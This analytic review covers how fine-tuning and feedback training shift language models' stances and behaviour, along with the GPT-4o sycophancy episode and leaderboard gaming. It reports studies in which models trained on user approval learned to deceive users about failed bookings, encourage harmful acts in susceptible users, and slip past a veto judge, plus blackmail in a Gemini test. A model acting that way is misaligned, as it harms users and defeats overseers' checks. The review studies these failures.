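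The models copied the stances in their training examples. On these topics, 72% of the WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Bhatia and colleagues classed 500 of the neutral WildChat conversations and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussion. Much of the "neutral position" on immigration therefore consisted of refusals to answer. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was meant to teach views on public policy.

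Raters may still share responsibility for a model's values despite this finding, because human feedback may have influenced the example answers the model learned from. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback before the WildChat conversations were recorded. Its readiness to refuse probably comes partly from OpenAI's raters and their instructions, and the Llama and Qwen models picked it up without any rater judging their own answers. If so, raters' preferences can pass from one model to another through supervised fine-tuning.

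### Ordinary preference data moved positions less

Bhatia and colleagues then trained these models further on preference data, using three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains against a reward model, with the usual penalty for distance from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model but still measures distance from the starting model. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the comparison with the starting model. It trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the other answer, by a set margin.

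The preference data came from HH-RLHF, which records crowdworkers' choices, and UltraFeedback, which a language model scored. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no" drift, but their figures for UltraFeedback can be read as less clear-cut. The table shows changes in percentage points.

| Topic | Stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | +5 | +7 | +11 |
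| | Neutral | −5 | −13 | −10 |
| Immigration | Support | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| | Neutral | −10 | −12 | −17 |
| Climate action | Support | +20 | +1 | +27 |
| | Neutral | −18 | −10 | −24 |

The 27-point rise in support for climate action is not minimal, although it is smaller than the 38-point change during fine-tuning. Neutral answers also became rarer in all nine combinations of topic and algorithm, which is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps the training only discouraged refusals. A model that stopped declining to discuss climate policy would probably support action, because most of the text it was trained on about the subject does. In that case its stance would move even if the feedback data contained no preference about climate policy.

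The explanation that Bhatia and colleagues give for the modest size of these changes is the value gap, the difference between the values that the preferred and rejected answers express. They measure it as the distance between the two answers' stance probabilities:

$$\text{value gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \left(p_s^{\text{preferred}} - p_s^{\text{rejected}}\right)^2}$$

If one answer clearly supports a topic and the other clearly opposes it, the gap is about 1.41, the largest possible. If the preferred answer is 30% supportive and 60% neutral, and the rejected one is 20% supportive and 70% neutral, the gap is 0.14. In both datasets most pairs had a very small gap, because the two answers took roughly the same side and differed in style or tone. When raters choose between two neutral answers on abortion, their choices can't teach a model which side to take, however strong their own views are.

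### When the preferred answers take a side

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built preference data with a wide value gap. They collected 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model answer each one twice, once supporting the topic and once opposing it. They then made two versions of the dataset from the same prompts and answers, with the supporting answer always marked as preferred in one and the opposing answer in the other.

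The table gives the average change in the share of the stance that the data favoured, in percentage points across the 11 topics. The averages are calculated from the paper's topic-by-topic results.

| Starting model | Winning answers | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned on WildChat | Supporting | 0 | +42 | +17 |
| | Opposing | +5 | +49 | +1 |
| Qwen 4B, fine-tuned on WildChat | Supporting | −2 | +44 | +15 |
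| | Opposing | +1 | +23 | 0 |
| Llama 3B, fine-tuned on Alpaca | Supporting | +5 | +11 | +2 |
| | Opposing | +36 | +27 | +2 |

DPO can change a model's positions a great deal, even though they drift little under ordinary preference data. On abortion, the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat moved 84 points towards support when supporting answers were preferred and 90 points towards opposition when opposing answers were preferred, so whoever supplied the preferences could have chosen the model's position.

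Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and only partly shifts the others. The Qwen results fit this account, since the model moved about twice as far towards support as towards opposition. But the Llama model moved slightly further towards opposition, which its earlier training had made rare. In their main example, they mistakenly write that support for immigration rises by 0.46 when training favours answers that oppose it. Their full results show that opposition rose by 0.46 and support fell by 0.06.

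They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the values set in fine-tuning, and the results for the models fine-tuned on WildChat support this. In the last row of the table, however, PPO moved the Llama model 36 points towards opposition, further than DPO did. That figure may be wrong, because the paper prints exactly the same magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models fine-tuned on Alpaca, almost certainly a copying error in one of them. Even so, at least one model moved a long way under PPO.

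A possible reason is that PPO can only reward answers the model generates. A model that is nearly always neutral rarely generates an opposing answer for the reward model to score highly, so PPO has fewer such answers to reinforce than it would with a model that takes sides. DPO doesn't have this limitation because its data already contains the opposing answers.

The measure seems to fail on questions about race, a problem the averages hide. The label GPT-4o had to judge for these questions was only "racism". When opposing answers won, DPO raised the Llama model's opposition by 15 points and its support by 18, as though it had become both more and less racist. GPT-4o probably counted some answers in favour of fighting racism as support for "racism".

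### The size of the penalty and the size of the steps

Developers who want to limit drift may be able to do so by adjusting $\beta$, which sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model in the PPO and DPO formulas that Bhatia and colleagues use. (It has the reverse meaning in the formulas of Shapira and colleagues.) A smaller $\beta$ therefore allows a larger change under both algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues get this right for PPO, but for DPO they state the opposite, that a smaller $\beta$ produced less drift because it kept the model closer to its starting point.

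The error is easy to see in their synthetic data, where the favoured side won every comparison. No finite reward gap fits those choices, so DPO keeps raising the log-odds of the favoured side until its loss is close to zero. If $\beta$ is 1, the loss falls to about 0.05 once the log-odds have moved by 3, but if $\beta$ is 0.1, they have to move by 30 to reach the same loss. If a smaller $\beta$ really did produce less drift in their runs, this is more likely because $\beta$ also scales the size of the first updates, so a short run with a small $\beta$ may end before the model has drifted much. A developer who followed their explanation and lowered $\beta$ to protect a model's values could end up with more drift after longer training.

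The three algorithms also had different learning rates. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues followed published recommendations for each method, which is reasonable if the aim is to copy common practice, but the differences in the algorithms' results may partly be due to the learning rates.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its penalty, and varying the penalty did change the amount of drift. But SimPO has no such penalty, and at the same low learning rate it also drifted much less than DPO. PPO's penalty was also weak, at 0.05, which corresponds to an optimisation pressure of 20. At that strength, ideal training would multiply the odds of an answer that scored half a point higher by about 22,000. A model that stayed where it was had either stopped far short of the ideal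 solution or been trained with a reward model whose scores barely depended on the stance. A fair comparison would train each method until its reward stopped rising.

### The same question inside Google

The Llama and Qwen experiments used small models and academic budgets. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal 2026 post by the company's interpretability team, gives evidence from a commercial system. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained to predict text, and gave them supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Gemini's usual mixture of examples. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through the later training stages, including reinforcement learning.

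The comparison covered several kinds of behaviour:

- the choices the models made in ethical dilemmas, and how often they seemed aware of being tested
- refusals of harmless requests and unsafe answers to harmful ones
- cheating on a programming task in which a script timed the model's solution
- a list of unwanted behaviours in the models' responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's site for developers

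The fine-tuned and production models had "remarkably similar" results, contrary to the team's initial expectations. The team now plans to try intervening at the fine-tuning stage. It limits its claim to Gemini and says future versions may differ.

This is valuable because very few companies publish a comparison between a product and an earlier, half-trained version. But it is limited as evidence about raters. The comparison treats all later training as one block, so it can't separate the effect of human ratings from the effect of automatically scored programming exercises. Language models did much of the grading, and the team thinks many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts were false alarms. Similar average scores could also hide a change that affects only some users.

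If example answers set a model's behaviour, a company might hope to fix a bad trait by deleting the examples that display it. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. The paper considers seven possible reasons and examines three traits, which it calls hereditary, that the fine-tuned Gemini has and other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. A trait that survives the removal of its visible examples would be hard to trace back to the raters who first rewarded it.

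### Rewarding users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the feedback comes from users who can be flattered or fooled, which neither of the projects above examined. They used a safety-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters.

A thumbs-up applies to one answer, so training methods that need pairs of answers don't fit. Williams and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, which learns from separate positive and negative ratings. In each round, the current model talked with simulated users, who rated the conversations, and training made the well-rated behaviour more likely. The rounds repeated with the updated model until ratings stopped improving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and smaller language models played the users.

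| Setting | Situation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | A user describes an urge, for example to take drugs | Support for the urge | To encourage it, and sometimes to explain how |
| Booking help | The booking tool fails, which the user can't see | No mention of the failure | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
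| Political questions | A user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model almost always behaved well, except in some cases in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. This is surprising because the method could only reinforce answers that the model wrote, and safety training had made harmful ones rare.

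Each training round starts from the result of the last, so the effects multiply, which helps explain the speed of the change. If each round multiplied the odds of encouraging a drug habit by ten (an invented figure), the share of answers that encouraged one would rise from 1% to 91% in three rounds.

The same behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and in preliminary tests of a different training method. Williams and colleagues argue that the imperfect feedback causes it, whichever training algorithm is used.

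### Finding the users who can be swayed

Most people who confide in a chatbot about drugs would not reward it for encouraging drug use. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy-style experiment with a mix of simulated users, some of whom approved of harmful support while the rest approved of sound advice. Each user had a short background implying that they were either gullible and dependent on the chatbot or independent.

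Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model learned to identify them and encouraged harmful behaviour in that group, while giving the others appropriate advice. The effect didn't depend on the word "gullible" or similar words, since other differences in the background also worked as cues.

A simplified example shows the incentive to treat users differently. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice gets 98% approval, and one that encourages everyone gets 2%. A model that distinguishes the groups and gives each the response it approves of gets 100%. An A/B test would show the third model as a clear improvement in user satisfaction, and a reviewer who read 50 of its conversations at random would find, on average, one that was harmful.

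The choice of rater affects which weaknesses a model can exploit. A model usually has no information about the contractor who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that contractors share on average. Users, however, reveal information about themselves in every message, and a chatbot with a memory feature accumulates a profile of them, so a model trained on their feedback can learn to exploit individual weaknesses. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, although in this case nobody planted it.

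Standard tests mostly did not detect the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test of toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable simulated users. When 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the scores did not differ from the starting model's. The test questions lacked the cues that triggered the behaviour.

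### Safeguards that moved the problem

Companies would not train on raw thumbs-up data without precautions, so Williams and colleagues tested two. One was to mix in data from HH-RLHF and another safety dataset, up to 75% of the training material. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy-style setting but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a company relying on those scores would have thought the precaution was working.

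The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to judge each conversation and veto the harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm with a strict cutoff, and a version that used vetoed conversations as negative examples. These often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking setting, the veto stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded. The model learned instead to cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This hides the tool's failure from the user and gives the judge much less to object to. In the therapy-style and political settings, the judge recognised most of the harmful answers and vetoed them, but training on the remaining borderline conversations still produced a model that misbehaved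 consistently.

Shapira and colleagues' proposed deduction for agreement also depends on a detector. A deduction is gentler than a veto and might behave differently, but the booking result suggests that neither should be trusted unless someone checks the subtle cases by hand.

Reading the model's reasoning might not help much either. Williams and colleagues trained a model on therapy-style chats in which 10% of users were susceptible, then let it write private notes before answering. The notes almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing, sometimes after misreading the user's situation. The notes had played no part in training. The researchers caution that such notes may not reflect how the model reaches its answers.

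### How far simulated people can stand in for real ones

The main weakness of this work is that all the ratings came from simulated users rather than people. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that determined what these users would approve of, and in three of the four settings every user was exploitable. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what optimisation does when such feedback exists, but not how common such feedback is.

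The 2% result weakens this objection, because it requires only that a few real users sometimes reward harmful answers. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues support this indirectly, since real people rated a chatbot higher when it took their side in a quarrel. But approving of flattery is very different from approving of encouragement to use heroin. The susceptible simulated users also gave a clear signal every time, while real thumbs ratings are sparse and noisy, which would slow the learning.

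Real users also discover some deceptions. A traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will not rate the chatbot highly again. Training in these experiments covered conversations of only one or two turns, so it could not account for such delayed reactions. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable for the results to mean much. They expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. Better methods could instead make it less effective where users notice the harm in time, but not where the harm stays hidden.

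*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which evaluators judged answers to factual and programming questions under time limits. Training on human feedback led models to mislead the evaluators about which answers were correct. The setting is less alarming than a conversation about drugs, but the evaluators were real people with no emotional stake in the outcome.

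Williams and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate because they expect outside evaluators to be harder to manipulate than users. That holds for manipulation that exploits personal weaknesses, which a model can't see in an anonymous evaluator. It is less clear for deception about facts. A user who runs a faulty program learns that it doesn't work, while a hurried contractor may approve it. So replacing users with contractors would reduce manipulation through personal weaknesses but might leave deception about facts unchanged or make it worse.

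Some companies have already trained chatbots for engagement. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Chai Research, which runs a chatbot app, described doing so. They also observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimise for user feedback. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the cases are few and a companionship app may attract more vulnerable users however its developers train it.

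### Why positions held while conduct changed

Differences in the data explain much of the apparent conflict between the two groups of experiments, one of which seems to show that later feedback hardly matters and the other that it can make a well-behaved model misbehave within a few rounds. In Williams and colleagues' settings, every rating depended on the behaviour in question, such as whether the model admitted that a booking had failed. In UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, most pairs of answers took the same side on immigration or abortion, so the ratings contained almost no information about which side was preferred. The theory predicts this difference, because a trait spreads only if answers that have it earn a higher reward. When Bhatia and colleagues used pairs of answers that clearly differed in position, DPO moved positions on abortion by 84 to 90 points.

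The amount of training pressure also differed. Bhatia and colleagues made three passes over a fixed preference dataset, at a low learning rate for two of their three methods. Williams and colleagues trained the model until ratings stopped rising, collecting fresh ratings of its newest answers each round. Training on a fixed dataset can reward only behaviour the dataset already contains, whereas fresh feedback lets the model discover tactics that nobody wrote down, such as doubting the weather in New York.

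The two groups also measured different things. Suppose training produces a model that agrees with every user who reveals an opinion on immigration. If half its users want more immigration and half want less, its average position stays in the middle. Many of the questions Bhatia and colleagues used reveal no clear opinion, and the model might answer those exactly as before. A company that tracked only the model's positions could therefore record no drift, even though the model had begun agreeing with each user.

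Google DeepMind's result is also consistent with this. It suggests that whatever Gemini's later training rewarded did not shift the behaviours the team tested. It does not rule out a shift at a company that adds a strong approval signal at that stage, since the effect depends on what the signal rewards and how much weight it gets.

Supervised fine-tuning can also carry a behaviour learned from user approval into the next model. Companies use existing models to write some of their example answers, and the experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemini all found that example answers have a strong and lasting influence. If a company trained one model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used its conversations as examples for the next, the new model could learn to please users before anyone had rated its answers. Removing the thumbs-up signal at that point would not remove the habit, and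 filtering the examples might not either.

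## Deployed systems: the GPT-4o update and public leaderboards

In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users supplied the approval. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on the approval of real users, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this episode because OpenAI published two posts about it and employees later talked to the New York Times.

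### OpenAI's account

GPT‑4o was the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it in about a year. OpenAI says that for each update, its teams tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into one model. The reward signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. OpenAI did not disclose how it weighted these signals.

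The April update combined changes to the model's use of feedback and its memory of past conversations with more recent data. Adding a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main check on sycophancy, an effect that adding a signal can have.

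The model then went through four kinds of check:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness looked good.
- Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes topics such as suicide.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length, and some reported that it "felt" slightly off.
- In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

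OpenAI did not specifically test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy before launch, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discourages it. The company had to choose between good metrics and the doubts of a few experienced people. It launched the update because users had responded well, and now calls that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

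OpenAI's two posts describe the role of thumbs votes differently. The first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described the votes as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models. The second, published later the same week, said the April update "introduced" an additional signal based on those votes. Both could be true if OpenAI had already used the votes in some other way, for instance to select example answers, and only now turned them into a reward signal. OpenAI has not explained whether this is what happened, and the answer affects how much of the problem can be attributed to the votes.

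### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues wondered why that mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

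For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT‑4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and compared them in A/B tests. A version known internally as HH won. The table compares OpenAI's statements with what employees told the newspaper.

| Question | OpenAI, in its posts | Hill and Valentino-DeVries, from interviews | Not public |
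|---|---|---|---|
| Did users' votes shape training? | Yes, as an additional reward signal | Yes, and teams later concluded that the exchanges users liked had carried too much weight | The weight |
| Did return rates shape training? | No statement | No report | Whether OpenAI has ever used them as a reward signal |
| Did return rates influence the choice of version? | "Usage patterns" were among the A/B measures, and users' positive response decided the launch | Yes, people with HH were more likely to come back daily, according to four employees | The size of the difference and the length of the test |
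| Did anyone warn about flattery? | Some testers disliked the tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing | The team responsible for tone discussed sycophancy in a dedicated Slack channel, according to three employees | The messages and their dates |

The accounts in the last row conflict. The Model Behavior team reportedly found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language, which is a fair description of sycophancy. OpenAI's version could be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, the company had a more specific warning than it admitted.

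The evidence that OpenAI used votes as a training signal is strong, because the company confirmed it against its own interest. The evidence for return rates is a press report about how the company chose between finished models. It does not show that OpenAI trained any model to make people return.

Choosing between finished models shapes behavior less strongly than training does. An essay on LessWrong, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, points out that an A/B test supplies only one bit of information per proposed update, namely whether to accept it. Picking the best of five candidates supplies at most about 2.3 bits, whereas training on votes can use information from every rated answer. But a single choice is enough to release a candidate that training has already made flattering. HH was one of several recipes, and the A/B test apparently selected the one that best retained users.

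The return rates that the employees describe also reflect what people actually did, which laboratory experiments did not measure. Participants in the live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, for example, only said that they would use the flattering chatbot again. However, HH differed from its rivals in more than flattery.

### Why the tests looked good

In a comment quoted by Fortune, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper guessed at the time that people prefer flattering answers in side-by-side comparisons but get annoyed once every answer flatters them. Annoyed users should come back less often, so the reported return rates fit this explanation poorly, unless the test ended before users grew tired of the flattery.

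Alternatively, the A/B test may have correctly measured what most users preferred. The complaints that led to the rollback came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", who mocked the chatbot for finding potential in a "soggy cereal cafe". Their tastes may have differed from the average user's. In that case, a larger test would have shown the preference for HH even more clearly, and OpenAI was right to overrule what most users preferred.

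In 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. Either way, a company that treats frequent use as proof of usefulness would count some of its worst-off users as successes.

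### Votes as a public target

Thumbs votes and return rates are private measures. A public leaderboard gives companies another reason to please voters, because a high rank attracts customers and press coverage. The best known is LMArena, now called Arena. In the audit by Movva and colleagues, its voters liked bold type and disliked refusals. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the votes, as in reward model training, but gives each model one score instead of scoring each answer. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

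Companies can test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used data on two million contests to count these private tests. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Google tested ten in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories tested none. A company could publish the score of its best variant and keep the others private. The researchers disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and competes with the companies they criticise.

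"The Leaderboard Illusion" argues that picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. In a test of this, two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other companies' models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a company that picks the highest of several noisy scores benefits from the noise. Each copy's standard error was about 11 points, and the highest of 27 independent scores is on average two standard errors above the true value. A company that tested 27 identical copies could therefore expect its highest score to be about 22 points too high by luck.

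The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two inconsistent figures for their own simulation, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena calls the simulation's spread arbitrary and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the effect shrinks to zero as new visitors vote on the released model.

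Arena's answer deals with luck, which affects the ranking's accuracy, but the gain that remains after new votes matters more for drift. Suppose that 27 variants differ in their true appeal to voters with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), and that each test has a standard error of 11. The top variant would lead the average by about 46 points in testing. New votes would remove about 11 points, and the other 35 would remain because voters do prefer that variant. Arena considers this a benefit, since the site "helps providers identify their best models". But "best" here means best liked by visitors, and in the Meta audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues those visitors favoured agreement with users' invalid moral claims.

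A second Cohere experiment gives some evidence of such differences. Two variants of a larger model, both finalists in the company's internal tests, scored 1097 and 1059. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance alone, but one pair is not enough to estimate how much variants usually differ.

Companies can also train for the leaderboard directly. Those that serve a model through their own interface receive every prompt that visitors send to that model, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. They also fine-tuned a model on training mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test of 500 prompts in the style of the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model hardly improved on other tasks. Arena replied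 that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge and no human votes, so the result doesn't measure a gain on the leaderboard. The objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the leaderboard. The experiment is decent evidence that a company can specialise in Arena's prompts without making its model better in general, but weaker evidence of how human voters would respond.

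### The Llama 4 entry and the new rules

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it entered a different model on the leaderboard from the one developers could download. Willison (2025) reproduces Arena's statement that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests and added the downloadable model to the leaderboard. According to Skila, a minor technology site, the customised version ranked second and the released one 32nd. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

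Meta's customised version of Llama 4 is the clearest public case of a company adapting a model to voters' taste to improve its ranking. Meta has not disclosed what reward signal it used, so outsiders can't tell whether this version differed mainly in layout and tone or also in how readily it disagreed. Developers who downloaded Llama 4 didn't get this version, so the drift stayed in the leaderboard entry and the harm fell on people who trusted the ranking.

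Arena has since tightened its rules. By September 2025 LMArena listed only publicly available models and marked a score as preliminary if the votes predated the model's release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* of 30 April 2026 requires companies whose models appear on the site shortly before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model if it differs. These rules still let companies choose the system prompt of a public model, and so adjust its tone for voters without retraining it. The October 2026 version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, no longer includes that permission.

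These changes make the ranking less misleading, but they don't weaken the incentive to please voters. Companies may still test several private variants and receive the results and conversation data. The rule against ranking unreleased versions also gives votes more influence on products, because a company that wants a high rank must now release the version voters liked, whereas Meta could keep its version for the leaderboard.

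Arena has also started to correct for biases in voting and to measure other things. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 it adjusted scores from one new source of votes, where voters tended to prefer the answer on the left and models had an advantage if their company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. In June it opened a leaderboard for models that carry out longer tasks, which uses signs such as retries, expressions of disapproval and whether people download the resulting files. In October it added an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished a task. A voter may miss a false claim of completion, so this index could penalise behaviour that votes reward. But Arena has commercial interests. Zhang's profile of Arena for Contrary Research lists $100 million in funding, and the changelog refers to Arena's "customers".

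### What companies say about engagement, subscriptions and ads

OpenAI's fullest statement on commercial measures is *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). The company wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people accomplish what they came for. It added that it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, and that people ChatGPT helps will decide to subscribe "for the long haul". It also said it had changed how it uses feedback since April and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no details.

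Commercial pressure continued. GPT‑5, which replaced GPT‑4o as the default that month, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff in a message that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report any of them saying that anyone changed a reward signal to meet the goal.

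In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT and promised that ads would not influence answers. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, published when the test started, repeated the promise about answers. These commitments rule out selling favourable answers to advertisers, but they don't mention return rates, which OpenAI had said it watches. A person who visits twice as often can see more ads even if no ad affects any answer, so advertising makes a version like HH more profitable without breaking either promise.

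Anthropic made a similar argument a few weeks later in *Claude is a space to think*. The company wrote that even clearly separated ads would create an incentive to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return, and that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and gains from the contrast. Subscriptions also reward return visits, though less directly, because a subscriber who stops finding the product useful eventually cancels.

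There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta has used return rates, subscriptions or advertising revenue as a reward signal for a chatbot. Chai Research is the documented exception among chatbot companies. The lack of evidence is only weak reassurance, because a company could use such a signal without outsiders noticing, and no company has published a full list of its signals and their weights. The public record indicates that OpenAI has used approval votes as a reward signal and considered return visits when judging the product.

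### What one uncontrolled case can establish

The April update changed several things at once and the rollback reversed them all together, so the improvement afterward indicates that something in the update made the model more sycophantic, but not what. Users' votes are the most likely cause, since experiments and theory both predict the effect. OpenAI was cautious, writing that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It also noted that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. The employees were more confident, saying that teams had found "the culprit", but no published experiment supports their account.

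OpenAI could separate the causes by retraining the April model without the thumbs signal, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how often the two versions agree with users' false beliefs. To test whether the signal and memory reinforced each other, it would need four versions, with both changes, with neither, and with each one alone. OpenAI may have done something like this in the week after the rollback, but if so, it has not published the results.

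OpenAI restored GG, a version released in late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those included GG. If OpenAI first used thumbs votes in training in April, something else must have caused GG's flattery. If it had used them earlier, as the first post seems to imply, the votes could explain both versions. The Decoder reported a different explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who said OpenAI deliberately trained ChatGPT to flatter because people reacted badly to honest descriptions of their personalities. This is one outsider's claim, but nothing published rules it out.

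Why OpenAI released the update is much better established than why the model flattered users. OpenAI knew about both the testers' doubts and the users' approval, and it states that it launched because of the approval. That explanation is enough to show, without a control group, that users' preferences decided which model people received.

One case can't show how often this happens or how much harm it does. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Some of these conversations began before the April update, and nobody knows how many such crises would have occurred with a less flattering model. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that estimate came from a sample taken after GPT‑5 had replaced GPT‑4o, so it gives no baseline for the spring.

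The case also became public because the flattery was absurd enough for people to share. GG's flattery was milder, and OpenAI kept GG to preserve the March gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people a day.

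## Reports from rating work: instructions, pay and shortcuts

Users' votes probably helped make ChatGPT flattering in April 2025. OpenAI also pays contractors to rate answers, and tells them to rate flattering answers lower. Outsiders know this because contractors have leaked documents and talked to reporters. Leaks and interviews are good evidence of what a company asks of raters and why raters take shortcuts, but poor evidence of how many do.

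### What OpenAI asks contractors to reward

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, draws on instruction guides, Slack channels and real ChatGPT prompts. Hundreds of contractors work on the project. A contractor opens a real user's prompt, which may be a whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several ChatGPT answers. The ratings run from one to seven, according to *Inside Project Lily*, a second-hand account in International Business Times.

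One guide describes an excellent answer as accurate, helpful and "appropriately warm". Contractors are supposed to mark down sycophancy, emojis, "AI-speak" and claims to human experience. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, ChatGPT may write "I found some information" but not "I know what that's like".

Many users would probably welcome that second sentence. Someone who has just described a bereavement might find it comforting and press thumbs-up. Similarly, participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues gave higher ratings to a chatbot that took their side. A contractor who follows the guide gives the sentence a low score, even if she likes it herself. Her score reflects OpenAI's decision about how ChatGPT should talk, so an audit of these ratings would partly measure the guide.

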